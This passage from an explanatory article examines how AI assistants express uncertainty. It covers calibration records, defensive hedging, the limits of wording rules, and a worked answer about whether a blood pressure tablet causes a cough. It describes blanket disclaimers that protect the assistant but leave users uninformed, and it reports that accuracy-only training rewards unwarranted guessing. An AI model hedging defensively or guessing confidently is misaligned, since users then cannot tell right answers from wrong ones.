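A calibration record would need many more questions. If 75 out of 100 "probably" answers were right, the true rate could plausibly be between 66% and 83%. With 2,000 answers, the range would narrow to about 73–77%. Developers would need that many for each expression in each subject, because a model's accuracy when it uses the same hedge can differ between geography and medicine.

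The record would also go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the Instant model in ChatGPT three times between 10 February and 16 March 2026. One update reduced unnecessary caveats, which may well have changed how often an unhedged answer was right. But once developers have a set of questions, they can rerun it with each release. They would have to keep the questions secret, or a model might do well because the answers were in its training data.

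Test questions can't fully replace checking the model's answers against real outcomes. For example, exam questions about side effects don't show how often the model is right when a worried person describes a symptom badly. Developers could estimate this better by asking some users, with their permission, what their doctor eventually found.

### Defensive hedging

**Defensive hedging** means expressing doubt to protect the adviser, whether or not the answer is uncertain. Its most familiar form in an assistant is the blanket disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor, and everyone is different." The same words appear with right and wrong answers, so they don't help readers tell the two apart.

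There is a reasonable case for disclaimers and hedging. Some users may not realise that an assistant can't examine them, and a short disclaimer corrects that. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required one for sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. Hedging may also preserve trust. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who had hedged was more resilient.

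Defensive hedging can even be the best policy for a model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose such a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right. The invented scores from the earlier table give these totals:

| Policy | Everyday questions | Dangerous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 70 | −10 |
| Always hedged | 58 | 38 |
| Confident when right, no answer when wrong | 90 | 90 |

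For the dangerous questions, always hedging is far better than never hedging, provided users heed the hedges. If they have seen the same disclaimer so often that they ignore it, a hedged mistake does as much damage as a confident one, and the score for "always hedged" falls from 38 to −37.

The interface can display the general warning, as ChatGPT's did when OpenAI wrote its 2025 rules, so the answer can give a specific one. An assistant that says "I can't see the rash" gives the user a reason to doubt its answer and a way to address that doubt, such as showing the rash to a pharmacist.

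Removing hedges also carries a risk. A developer that cuts caveats because users find them annoying will improve the answers only if the model still hedges the claims it gets wrong.

### Why better wording can't fix a badly calibrated model

A rule about wording turns some signal inside the model into words. If that signal is the same for right and wrong answers, the wording can't help readers tell them apart.

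Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Following a rule, it writes "almost certainly" in the 50 answers where its internal confidence is highest and "possibly" in the other 50.

| | Right answers among 50 "almost certainly" | Right answers among 50 "possibly" |
|---|---|---|
| Informative signal | 46 | 24 |
| Uninformative signal | 35 | 35 |

In the first row, the words are useful, though "possibly" is vague for answers that are right 48% of the time. Software could replace the two phrases with "92%" and "48%". In the second row, both phrases accompany answers that are right 70% of the time. Labeling every answer "probably (70%)" would make the model perfectly calibrated, but as unhelpful as Ben, the mechanic who gave every battery the same chance of failing.

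Even the repair in the first row needs more than a rule about wording, because someone has to mark the answers to get the 92% and 48% figures. Those figures may not hold for another subject.

Making an assistant's uncertainty signal more informative requires training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that training models to predict the next word and testing them only on accuracy both reward unwarranted guessing. Instructing a model to "express uncertainty" doesn't remove those rewards.

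Good wording can make a badly calibrated model more dangerous. When a good doctor gives a round figure, names the group it applies to and lists reasons, those details are signs of careful work, but a model can supply the same details for a false claim. Longer explanations have also made people trust answers more without helping them spot the wrong ones.

### Is the tablet causing the cough?

Suppose a user writes, "I started a blood pressure tablet last month and now I have a cough. Is it the tablet?" Blood pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors are well known for causing a dry cough. Their names end in "-pril", as in ramipril.

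An assistant might answer vaguely, "Coughs can have many causes, and it's possible that your medication is a factor. Everyone is different. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional." This is all true, but it would be equally true of almost any drug and any symptom. The user still doesn't know whether the tablet is a likely cause or how soon to see someone.

An assistant would be too precise if it told a user, "There is a 66.7% probability that your tablet is causing your cough." The decimal suggests a measurement, but the assistant doesn't know which tablet she takes. If she believed the answer, she might stop taking the tablet, and her blood pressure could rise.

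The leaflet can mislead her in the other direction. If it says that cough is "common" and "may affect up to 1 in 10 people", that figure covers everyone who takes the drug. She already has a cough, so the chance that the tablet caused it could be higher than 10%, but she might take 10% as the upper limit.

In an invented trial, 150 of 1,000 people who took a tablet developed a cough, compared with 50 of 1,000 similar people who took a dummy tablet. The tablet therefore caused about 100 extra coughs.

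- **How often the drug causes a cough:** 100 of the 1,000 people who took it, or 10%.
- **How likely it is to have caused this cough:** 100 of the 150 people who took it and had a cough, or 67%.

The second figure depends on how common other coughs are. In a bad winter, 300 of the 1,000 people might have caught a cough anyway. The drug would still cause about 100 coughs, but that would be only 25% of the 400 total. The figure also depends on the symptoms. If 80 of the 100 drug coughs are dry and come without a cold, compared with 60 of the other 300, then the chance that the tablet caused a dry cough without a cold is 80 in 140, or 57%.

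An answer built from the practices that hold up might read:

> Your tablet is probably causing the cough if its name ends in "-pril". I'd put the chance at roughly 50–80% if your cough is dry and you haven't had a cold. In a trial, about 10 in 100 people who took this kind of tablet got a cough because of it. If your cough started before the tablets, or you have a fever, something else is more likely to be the cause. It's safer to keep taking the tablet for now, because your blood pressure could rise if you stop. I'd ask your doctor or pharmacist this week whether you should switch to another type. If your face, lips or tongue swell or you have trouble breathing, you need an ambulance. What is the tablet called, and when did the cough start?

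The first sentence answers the question and states the condition it depends on. The 50–80% range is wide because the assistant has no figure for how common coughs are at the moment. The range is based on trial counts and stated assumptions, not on the model's confidence. The "10 in 100" figure has its own sentence, which specifies the group it covers, so the user is less likely to confuse it with the chance that the tablet is causing her cough. She can see why the advice not to stop taking the tablet is cautious, and she and her doctor still decide whether to switch.

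OpenAI's 2025 Spec had a similar example, about a user who felt dizzy on standing up. The approved answer named the most likely cause, suggested standing up slowly and described when to see a doctor. It gave no numbers, which seems right when the assistant has no counts to quote. The Spec classed a bare diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension", as a violation.

The cough answer is much longer than the vague one, and some users will read only the first line. If the answer has to be shorter, the assistant should cut the trial figure first and then the percentage range. It should keep the advice about stopping the drug, contacting a pharmacist and calling an ambulance, because that advice protects the user even if the assistant is wrong about the drug.
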